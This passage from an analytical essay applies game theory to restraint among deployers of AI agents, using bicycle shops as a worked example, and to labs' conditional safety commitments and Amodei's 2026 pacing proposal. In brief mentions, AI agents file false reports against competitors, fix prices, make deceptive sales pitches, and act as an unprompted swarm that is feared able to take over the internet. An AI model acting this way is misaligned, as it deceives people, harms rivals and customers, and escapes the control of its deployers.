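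The middle range remains, but it is now a prisoner's dilemma that quick retaliation can solve. The shops' version has the same form. If the lead gain and the catch-up gain are both 4 and the rival's damage is 3, the game is a deadlock when own harm is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1 and 4, and harmony when it is above 4. In the middle range, an agreement is therefore possible because the owners can retaliate and can see when to do so, not because they share the risk of disaster.

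**Many deployers.** A footnote in *Racing to Ruin* extends one result to any number of firms. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, each can stop knowing that all the others will follow. But this requires perfect observation, and the result fails if even one firm can't be relied on to follow.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose a fixed research effort and can't respond to one another. Each lab adds to a shared danger but takes account of only the part of that added danger that falls on itself. A lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.050 when there are two labs, 0.083 when there are three, and 0.106 when there are four. These figures assume that adding labs divides the same total danger among more of them. If each lab instead brings its own danger, individual labs may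 slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover up to five labs.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a rule that binds all three would cut it to 6%. If one lab adopts the rule alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance falls to 57%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Similarly, in a city with sixteen shops, one owner's good example would probably achieve far less than an agreement that all sixteen kept. A shop whose only risk is its own refunds can ignore this problem, because it keeps the full benefit of its restraint.

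**When deployers disagree about the danger.** Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how the hazard depends on the distance from safety. If one firm thinks the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, it will race, and a rival that puts it between the cutoffs will race too, as the worried shop owner did beside the skeptic. Suppose instead that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and that the more worried firm puts the hazard at 1.2 and starts in front. It will slow down even though its rival is racing, until the rival catches up. After that, holding back can't make it any safer, so it will start racing again. A cautious retailer facing the risk of a citywide ban could likewise tighten its agent's limits while that agent is the likeliest to provoke the ban, then loosen them once a rival's agent is just as aggressive.

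## Reputation with customers, insurers and other deployers

A retailer also depends on people who have no agent in the contest. Customers can shop elsewhere, an insurer can raise its premium, and a supplier can ask for payment in advance. When own harm is 2, a retailer gains only 2 million by maximizing while its rival is restrained, so restraint is the better choice if these outsiders' responses would cost it more than that.

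### Where else customers can go

Suppose a maximizing shop has a 30% chance of becoming known for its tricks, which would lose it business worth 10 million. The expected penalty of 3 million lowers T, the shop's payoff from breaking an agreement that its rival keeps, from 12 to 9. Joint restraint pays 10, so the shop no longer wants to break the agreement.

If both shops maximize, customers who dislike the tricks may have nowhere better to buy a bicycle. In that case, the penalty disappears and P stays at 7. But if customers or insurers penalize a maximizing shop even when its rival is just as bad, P falls to 4.

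| Penalty on a maximizing shop | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough |
| 3, only if the rival is bounded | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Assurance game | 80% |
| 3, whatever the rival does | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Assurance game | 50% |
| 5, whatever the rival does | 7 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Harmony | 0% |

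A penalty that depends on the rival's restraint cannot produce harmony, because it doesn't change P. Even if the penalty rose to 10 million, an owner would still need to see at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will show restraint. The penalty also works only if customers compare shops and have a restrained one to move to. If the restrained shop gains the 3 million in business that the other loses, S rises from 3 to 6, and the confidence needed falls from 80% to 50%.

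One shop that never maximizes can preserve the penalty for all the others. The family business with own harm of 7 would do this if it had enough bicycles and staff to serve everyone who left its competitors.

Insurers don't need a restrained shop for comparison, since they can price each shop's risk separately. In the earlier insurance example, a flat-premium policy that covered 80% of claims cut the shop's own harm from 5 to 1. If the insurer charged 4 million more for a maximizing agent, to match the extra claims it would expect to pay, the shop's own harm would return to 5 and the game would be an assurance game. But the insurer would have to know throughout the year which agent the shop was running. It would also have no reason to charge for a trick that never leads to a claim.

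### Accidents are easier to see than ambition

Customers rarely see an agent's instructions, but they hear about accidents, which also happen to restrained shops. Suppose a publicized accident costs a shop 10 million, and the yearly chance of one is 30% with a maximizing agent and 15% with a bounded one. Expected payoffs then fall from 12 million to 9 million for a shop that maximizes alone, and from 10 million to 8.5 million for each shop under joint restraint. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, even though customers punish maximizing shops twice as often.

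A careful owner could do better still by telling a maximizing agent to avoid anything that might make the news. If this cut the chance of a publicized accident to 10%, the shop would earn 11 when its rival used a restrained agent, and customers would punish it less often than the rival. Someone has to read the agent's instructions and logs to penalize ambition instead of bad luck. An insurer or a large supplier could demand access to them as a condition of doing business, but a customer buying one bicycle couldn't.

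### Doubt about what kind of owner the rival is

Economists often treat a person's reputation as what others believe about the type of player they are. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate for a while even when they know which round will be last, although reasoning backwards from that round should lead them to defect throughout.

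Kreps and colleagues suppose that one player sees a small chance, ε, that the other can only play tit-for-tat. An ordinary player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because a single unprovoked defection would give it away and both would defect from then on. They prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. If no other equilibrium would be better for both players, they cooperate as long as the number of rounds left is more than

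1 + (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

The formula uses payoffs rescaled so that joint cooperation is worth 1 and joint defection 0. A lone defector gets a, and a lone cooperator gets b. For the shops, a is 5/3 and b is −4/3. With ε at 10%, the limit is about 90 rounds. Two owners who choose agents monthly, and know that the market will close in ten years, would therefore choose restrained agents for at least the first two and a half years, if they didn't discount later profits. They would probably continue for much longer, because the limit is loose. In one case where Kreps and colleagues expect defection only in the last round, the formula allows defection in ten.

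A second version of the model fits the choice of agent more closely. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers joint cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as any shop owner with own harm above the lead gain of 4 would. An owner with own harm of 2 can then profit by acting like one with own harm of 5. Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because it happens only if each player expects it from the other. It also requires each player to be unsure of the other's preferences. If everyone knows that one owner's own harm is 2, that owner will certainly maximize in the last round, so the other will too, and the backward reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

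In these models, each player must see exactly what the other did, but no outsider has to observe anything. Each shop would have to see the other's instructions from last month, which last month's sales figures don't reveal. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory in a laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found it predicted behavior well.

The same reasoning can also apply to a reputation for aggression. Kreps and colleagues took their method from their work on the chain-store paradox, in which an established store fights the first few newcomers at a loss to deter later ones. A bicycle shop could profit from being known for an agent that starts ruinous price wars.

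### Enforcement among changing partners

A shop's agent may bargain with suppliers' agents every week but rarely meet the same one twice. Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that cooperation can survive even then, because others punish a defector on the victim's behalf.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) describes how a contagion strategy can sustain cooperation when each member of a community knows only what has happened in its own dealings. Anyone who meets a defector starts to defect against everybody, which turns those partners into defectors too, until the damage reaches whoever began it. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so among 1,000 deployers defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. If deployers are patient enough, the prospect of that damage deters the first breach.

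Contagion works badly in large groups that contain a few members who will defect whatever happens. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each member has even a small independent chance of being such a defector, average payoffs in a large enough group of anonymous players fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the rest are. One more defector hardly changes what anyone sees, so members have little reason to cooperate. Recognizing partners doesn't solve the problem if any two of them rarely meet. Among thousands of deployers, some will surely run maximizing agents whatever the others do, including shops that trade under names they can abandon.

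Mistakes also cause problems for community enforcement. According to *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Kandori's model and many later ones leave out noise. Glenn Ellison later showed that a modified form of contagion can withstand rare, unrelated errors, but Wolitzky explains that this result doesn't hold if the group grows while the error rate stays the same.

Kandori's other result is stronger but requires more information. Each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes by fixed rules according to the member's conduct. With suitable labels, patient members can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Someone has to observe each dealing and update the labels, and every deployer has to see the label of whoever it is dealing with. The rules also have to distinguish a deployer that exploits a restrained partner from one that punishes a known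 offender, or deployers will be unwilling to punish.

Online marketplaces already use such labels in the form of ratings, and Wolitzky describes two of their weaknesses. A trader with a bad rating can return under a new name, so newcomers get worse terms for a while. Traders also retaliate against bad ratings. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings in return. A public register of restrained deployers would face both problems, as well as false reports like those that Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed against their competitors.

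### When customers stop checking

Reputation also needs an audience that stays attentive. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models companies that make safe or unsafe AI products, and users who can adopt all products, refuse them all, follow random recommendations or pay for reliable reports. In the main version, a company earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays an extra 0.1 to make its product safe. Reliable reports are right 90% of the time.

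If every user pays for reliable reports, a safe company earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so safe products take over. Many users then stop paying for reports and adopt everything to save money, and unsafe products return until the reports are worth paying for again. This cycle kept cooperation fairly high, but 38.6% of the starting points that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried led to a market with only unsafe products and no users.

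The same arithmetic applies to shops. If reviewers judge a shop correctly with probability r, the expected reward for restraint is (2r − 1)V, where V is the value of their readers' business to the shop. To outweigh the 2 million gained by maximizing alone, V must exceed 2.5 million if reviewers are right 90% of the time, and 10 million if they are right 60% of the time. But Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to a product's own users. Shoppers who hate hidden fees may be happy with an agent that cheats suppliers and passes on some of the savings.

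*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same company repeatedly, and treats trust as checking less often. A user who checks every time will buy from an unsafe company only once, but one who never checks will keep buying, so only a fine larger than the cost of safety deters the company from being unsafe. In the model, safe products become widespread when fines are at least that large and users can still check occasionally. Someone buying a bicycle can easily check the last page of the checkout, but can't check the warranty until something breaks.

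### Exposure in short and long races

How much a company loses when its unsafe conduct is exposed depends on when it expects to make its money. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled two teams racing to dominate a market for an AI technology. A safe team pays 1 per round for safety. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster (50% faster in the main example), but it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The teams share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. In each round, an unsafe team may also be found out, and it then earns nothing from the market that round. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain this loss as customers refusing to use the product because of safety concerns.

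With a 60% risk of a setback, the formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| Length of race | Chance of exposure per round | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 0 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 rounds | 30% | 60.7 | 51.0 | 30.7 | 1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 0 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Assurance game |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 30% | 0.68 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 1.32 | Harmony |

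In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so losing customers hardly matters. In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so income from customers matters far more than the prize. Han and colleagues also considered a lasting penalty, in which an exposed team loses its market income in all later rounds. This penalty made no difference in the short race and had the same effect as certain exposure in the long one.

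These results assume that a team exposed as unsafe can still collect the prize. If customers were more than about 17% likely to reject an unsafe winner's final product, the short race in the table would become an assurance game. Bicycle shops are closer to the long race, because they earn their money month by month and no shop captures the whole city's market. Reputation should therefore restrain them more than it restrains a company that expects to dominate its market within a year or two.

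Han and colleagues divide short races into three zones by the risk of a setback. Below 33%, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones. Above 78%, safe conduct prevails as teams copy whoever is more successful. The range between, which they call the dilemma zone, contains two games. It is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67%, then an assurance game in which unsafe conduct is risk-dominant, so better information about rivals could help there without any penalty.

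In a long race, frequent exposure can also discourage risks that would benefit both teams. With a 10% risk of a setback and a 60% chance of exposure per round, each team does best by being safe and earns about 1.0 a round, although each would earn 1.16 if both were unsafe. Without exposure, both would choose to be unsafe and each would earn 1.8. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise social welfare in such cases. But they measure welfare as the average benefit to the racing teams, which leaves out harm to customers, often the reason for monitoring.

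Cimpeanu and colleagues found that unsafe conduct is much rarer when a few firms have far more connections than the rest. They suggest focusing on those few firms. A restraint agreement might likewise work best if it includes the deployers with the most competitors.

### Promises that carry a sanction

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), lets teams choose whether they can be punished. Before a short race begins, two teams can each promise to act safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A team that then breaks it loses speed as a punishment, while a team that never promised can take risks without being punished.

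In the dilemma zone, these commitments reduced unsafe conduct more than punishment alone did. Teams willing to commit acted safely with each other but not with those that refused, so a team gained no advantage over them by refusing. In the low-risk zone, punishing all unsafe conduct lowered welfare by suppressing risks that were worth taking for both teams. Voluntary commitments avoided this because teams that wanted to take those risks didn't sign.

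The punishment has to be strong enough, such as a sanction that cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below a safe team's speed of 1. But if punishing slows the punisher just as much, some unsafe teams sign the commitment and cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheater's public reputation could be a more effective punishment. In their earlier model, however, losing customers during a short race did almost nothing to deter a team that could still collect the prize.

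Shop owners could use the same arrangement, with a marketplace imposing the penalty. An owner who broke a promise to use a bounded agent would lose their place in the listings for a few months, while an owner who had promised nothing would keep theirs. The marketplace would need a way to inspect the agent. Customers would also have to care about the promise, or a shop that uses a maximizing agent would lose nothing by not making it.

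### What insurers and buyers have done so far

Insurers have begun to treat AI agents as a separate risk. Conventional policies were not designed for agents, and disputes may already be forming, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker under a cyber policy and who is liable for the losses it causes. Harbor, a start-up, is building insurance for agents (Sellers, 2026, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*). In November 2026 the insurance broker Lockton warned that transactions by autonomous agents could change how insurers assess and price risks, because human safeguards are becoming less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human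 oversight*).

A warning about future prices falls well short of a discount for bounded agents. With own harm of 2, the bicycle shop would prefer to match a restrained rival only if its premium were more than 2 million a year lower with bounded agents. It would choose restraint whatever the rival did only if the difference were more than 4 million. These reports don't establish that any insurer offers a difference that large.

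Most of the evidence on buyers comes from scandals at large technology companies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that Google adjusted its AI search answers in 2024 after one of them recommended putting glue on pizza. In 2019, Apple apologized and began asking users for permission after the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. In both cases, the public could understand the embarrassing result without knowing how hard a system was pursuing its goal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as open questions how scandals affect developers' incentives and whether users' adoption decisions slow or speed up risky races. As for investors, the planned share sale may have influenced OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had other reasons to be careful.

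Some forms of reputation reward aggressive agents. Andon Labs judges the agents in its vending machine simulation by their final bank balance, which misconduct such as price fixing can raise. A shop owner who chose an agent by that figure alone would therefore be selecting partly for misconduct. El and Zou's simulated customers also bought more in response to deceptive sales pitches.

Lenders and suppliers can have a similar effect if they judge a shop by its sales. Suppose they offer better terms to whichever shop is growing faster, and those terms are worth 1.5 million to a shop that maximizes while its rival is restrained. Even with the expected penalty of 3 million from customers, T rises from 9 to 10.5, and the shop again does better by breaking the agreement.

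## Clauses that make restraint conditional on what others do

Customers and insurers respond to a maximizing agent on terms that no shop owner controls. Two owners who want firmer terms can write trigger clauses into their restraint agreement. A trigger clause starts, suspends or ends an obligation when a stated event occurs. Three kinds matter here:

- An entry clause binds a deployer only once enough others have joined.
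- A release clause frees a deployer if a rival defects.
- A penalty clause fixes the response to a breach in advance, such as a fine or a lost deposit.

### What an entry clause settles

Suppose each shop can sign a promise to use a bounded agent, and the promise takes effect only if both sign. Without an agreement, both shops maximize. A shop's payoffs are then:

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
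|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | R | P |
| **Refuse** | P | P |

A shop that signs never gets S, the payoff for holding back alone. Signing is at least as good as refusing whenever joint restraint beats joint maximizing, as it does in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. A second signature raises each shop's payoff from 4 to 10 when own harm is 5, and from 7 to 10 when own harm is 2.

Once both owners have signed, the two games differ in whether cheating is profitable. In the assurance game, where own harm is 5, a shop that secretly returns to a maximizing agent gets 9 million per period instead of 10 million, so it loses 1 million by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, where own harm is 2, it gets 12 million, a gain of 2 million per period until someone catches it. An entry clause can therefore solve an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it solves only the problem of getting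 everyone to join.

Even in the assurance game, a conditional clause works only if each owner can verify what the other is running. An owner who plans to cheat can still sign, so after both have signed, an owner with own harm of 5 still needs to be 50% sure that the rival will comply. An inspection is a better trigger than a signature. The promise could take effect on the day an auditor confirms that both shops have installed bounded agents.

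If the auditor could also watch continuously and free one shop the moment the other changed its instructions, neither shop could collect T even for a day. The clause would then solve the prisoner's dilemma as well, but real audits are slower than that.

With more shops, the owners have to decide how many must join. If the clause requires all sixteen shops in the city, and each independently has a 95% chance of joining, it takes effect only 44% of the time. If fourteen are enough, it takes effect about 96% of the time, but members may then have to hold back alongside one or two maximizing shops. At own harm of 2, every owner would like to be one of the two who stay out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires full participation from a fixed group. It can take effect only after all 44 states it names ratify it, and several still haven't.

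### The price of a false alarm

A release clause protects a shop whose rival breaks the agreement. Grim trigger is the harshest version, because it frees the injured shop forever. Suppose own harm is 2 and δ is 0.9, and that in each period there is a 10% chance that one owner wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, which ends the agreement for good. The value of the agreement to each shop, V, is then given by

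V = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 70)

The 70 is the value of joint maximizing forever, 7/(1 − 0.9). Solving for V gives about 86, compared with 100 if there were no false alarms and 70 with no agreement at all. Mistakes destroy nearly half of what the agreement could have added. Better drafting can recover most of the loss:

| What happens after an alarm | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|
| Permanent release at once | 86 |
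| Release for two periods, then a return to restraint | 96 |
| An inspection that clears nine in ten false alarms, then permanent release | 98 |
| The same inspection, then release for two periods | Over 99 |

The inspection needs a grace period between the alarm and the release, but a real cheat also profits from that delay. Under the terms in the last row, a shop that cheats gains 2 million in each of two periods, worth 3.8 million today, and then loses 3 million in each of the next two, worth 4.6 million today. The loss exceeds the gain by 0.8 million, which is still just enough to deter cheating.

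A shop should be able to use the grace period only to prove that it didn't breach the agreement. If it can also use the time to fix a real breach without consequences, it can collect its 2 million and breach the agreement again next quarter.

The owners can also make the response proportionate to the breach. If one shop's agent exceeds the agreed advertising budget, the other shop could lift its own advertising cap but keep its ban on hidden fees. Mistakes and retaliation then do less damage. The clause should also state what an offender must do to be trusted again, such as passing two inspections in a row, because otherwise a shop that has broken the agreement once has no reason to stop.

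### When the release becomes an excuse

A shop that wants to maximize can use a release clause as an excuse. It needs only an ambiguous event, such as a bad month for sales, and the right to decide for itself what the event means. In the earlier reputation example, customers' disapproval cut the payoff for breaking the agreement from 12 to 9. A shop that can plausibly blame its rival may escape that penalty and get the full 12. The rival may also respond slowly while it checks whether it did something wrong.

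The default matters because evidence about what rivals are doing is usually poor. A clause can require a deployer to stay restrained unless there is good evidence that a rival has defected, or it can leave the deployer free unless there is good evidence that its rivals are restrained. The two wordings have the same effect when deployers can fully observe one another, but without good evidence either way, only the first binds them.

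A penalty clause avoids some of these problems because the agreement continues after a breach. Suppose an auditor's test flags 80% of real breaches and 10% of periods without a breach. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine by 70 percentage points, so at own harm of 2, a fine above 2.9 million is enough to deter it. If the fine goes to the other shop, each shop receives as much in mistaken fines as it pays on average, whereas a mistaken release makes both shops poorer.

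Someone has to be able to collect the fine, though. A deposit held by a third party would help, especially if a shop can abandon the name it trades under. The voluntary commitments in the previous section combined an entry clause with a penalty clause, and the shops need both when own harm is 2.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

The most prominent conditional promises come from companies that develop AI. They concern the pace of development and the safeguards on new models, so they don't directly limit the ambition of anyone's pricing agent. Deployers could use clauses of the same form, but most of the triggers would have to be different.

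OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one of the earliest such clauses. OpenAI worried that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

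The promise in OpenAI's Charter is closest to an entry clause, because an obligation starts when another project meets certain conditions. But the other project doesn't have to promise anything in return, and OpenAI decides whether that project's values are good enough. The promise makes sense if coming second to a careful rival (S) is better than a close race (P), as it is in both harmony and chicken. In chicken, the Charter would also settle that the project that is behind gives way.

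In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which contains no such promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further." He doesn't mention the Charter, so the statement neither renews the promise nor expressly withdraws it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, treats the omission as the end of the promise. An expectation of future collaboration has no trigger and no stated obligation, so a rival can't rely on it as it could have relied on the Charter.

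### Terms about competitors in the safety frameworks

The large developers also publish safety frameworks describing their tests and safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) states that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

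Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the sentence when it appeared, but its conditions make it better than a bare release clause. The confirmation requirement works like a grace period, and the limit on how far safeguards may fall makes the response graded. The public notice gives the accused rival a chance to object. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and none of the four requires it to restore its safeguards if the rival later adds some.

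The condition about overall risk resembles Conitzer's example of a flammable house, where a second candle adds no danger once the neighbor has lit one. OpenAI could most easily meet this condition when a rival has already created most of the risk. The wording may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

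Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally. The first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On its face, that promise didn't depend on what anyone else did. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The right to revise therefore gave the early versions a kind of release clause.

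In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

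An appendix contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

The first applies when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

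If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall protection and delay as needed to do so. This is an entry clause that requires everyone to join, so a single careless competitor can keep it from taking effect.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better protection if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do this. The promise requires little of Anthropic, but it could spread low-cost improvements that a company would otherwise ignore.

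Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. It adds that it may pause in other circumstances too. The 2023 policy bound Anthropic until the company revised the text, whereas the entry clause leaves it free until it has strong evidence about everyone else. This change of default matters a great deal when rivals' safeguards are hard to see.

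Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has no comparable trigger. It explains that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. The framework describes these payoffs but sets no rule for how the company will respond to them. The passage could equally introduce an entry clause or justify doing less.

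| Document | Trigger | Kind of clause | Order of payoffs it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | One-sided entry | S > P |
| OpenAI, framework | A rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards | Release | P > S |
| Anthropic, when in the lead | No rival is close | Entry, with release when the lead ends | R > T while ahead |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | All relevant rivals can show that risk is contained | Entry | R > T |
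| Anthropic, better protections | A rival has a better measure at similar cost | Entry, without delay | Little, as matching is cheap |
| *Frontier Safety Framework* | None | None | Restraint helps society most if all join |

A release clause is weak evidence about which game its author expects, because players in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game want to match a maximizing rival. Entry clauses are more informative. Anthropic promises to match careful rivals and to hold back when it is ahead, which presents it as preferring mutual restraint (R) to maximizing while others hold back (T). It also refuses to hold back alone, which presents it as preferring mutual maximizing (P) to unilateral restraint (S). Together these preferences make an assurance game.

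However, these statements are Anthropic's account of its own preferences, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same words. None of these clauses sets a penalty for the company's own breach. One would expect this both from companies that think assurance is enough and from companies that would rather keep their options open.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of agents could do without being asked. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without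 stopping training or technical progress.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for anyone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This requires coordination across the industry and, for some of it, help from governments.
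3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the possible agreements, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses to a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei considers the hardest to reach.

The unilateral step provides the verification that an entry clause depends on, though it doesn't slow Anthropic down by itself. Amodei calls the step the key to verifying any commitment on pace. It can also let rivals learn of a breach sooner, which helps in a prisoner's dilemma too.

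The other two steps are conditional, and Amodei set a limit on them. He wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects there would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore prefers racing a rival that doesn't slow down (P) to slowing down alone (S). For a speed limit on self-improvement, he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. In effect, he claims that the last bit of speed adds less advantage than harm, so mutual restraint (R) is better than racing while the other side holds back (T). If he is right about both, the countries are in an assurance game.

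### Who agreed, and to what

The proposal followed several months of similar calls. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, Anthropic had called in June for slowing or suspending development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development.

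*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the other large laboratories replied within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through."

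These commitments are quite different. Musk's three words don't commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Hassabis endorsed a direction. Altman went further and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but didn't think OpenAI had to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they regulate.

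OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed three days after the essay that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has also pledged to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

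Later in the year, OpenAI made a more specific proposal for a series of capability thresholds, at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going on. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from 1 December, OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, which is also the usual argument for an entry clause. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. Until the companies settle both, nobody can tell whether a rival has broken such an agreement.

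### Assurance or cheap talk

A chief executive who says "I will slow down if the others do" could be describing an assurance game. But Aumann's objection to promises applies here too, since an executive who planned to keep racing would have reason to say the same thing.

Outsiders have questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader even if the danger were small. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for more regulation while seeking an exemption from antitrust law, which the FTC helps enforce.

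Neither criticism shows that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. A leading company that profits from a slowdown has a high R, which gives it a reason both to want the agreement and to keep it. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether R exceeds T, and a company's self-interest could make either payoff larger.

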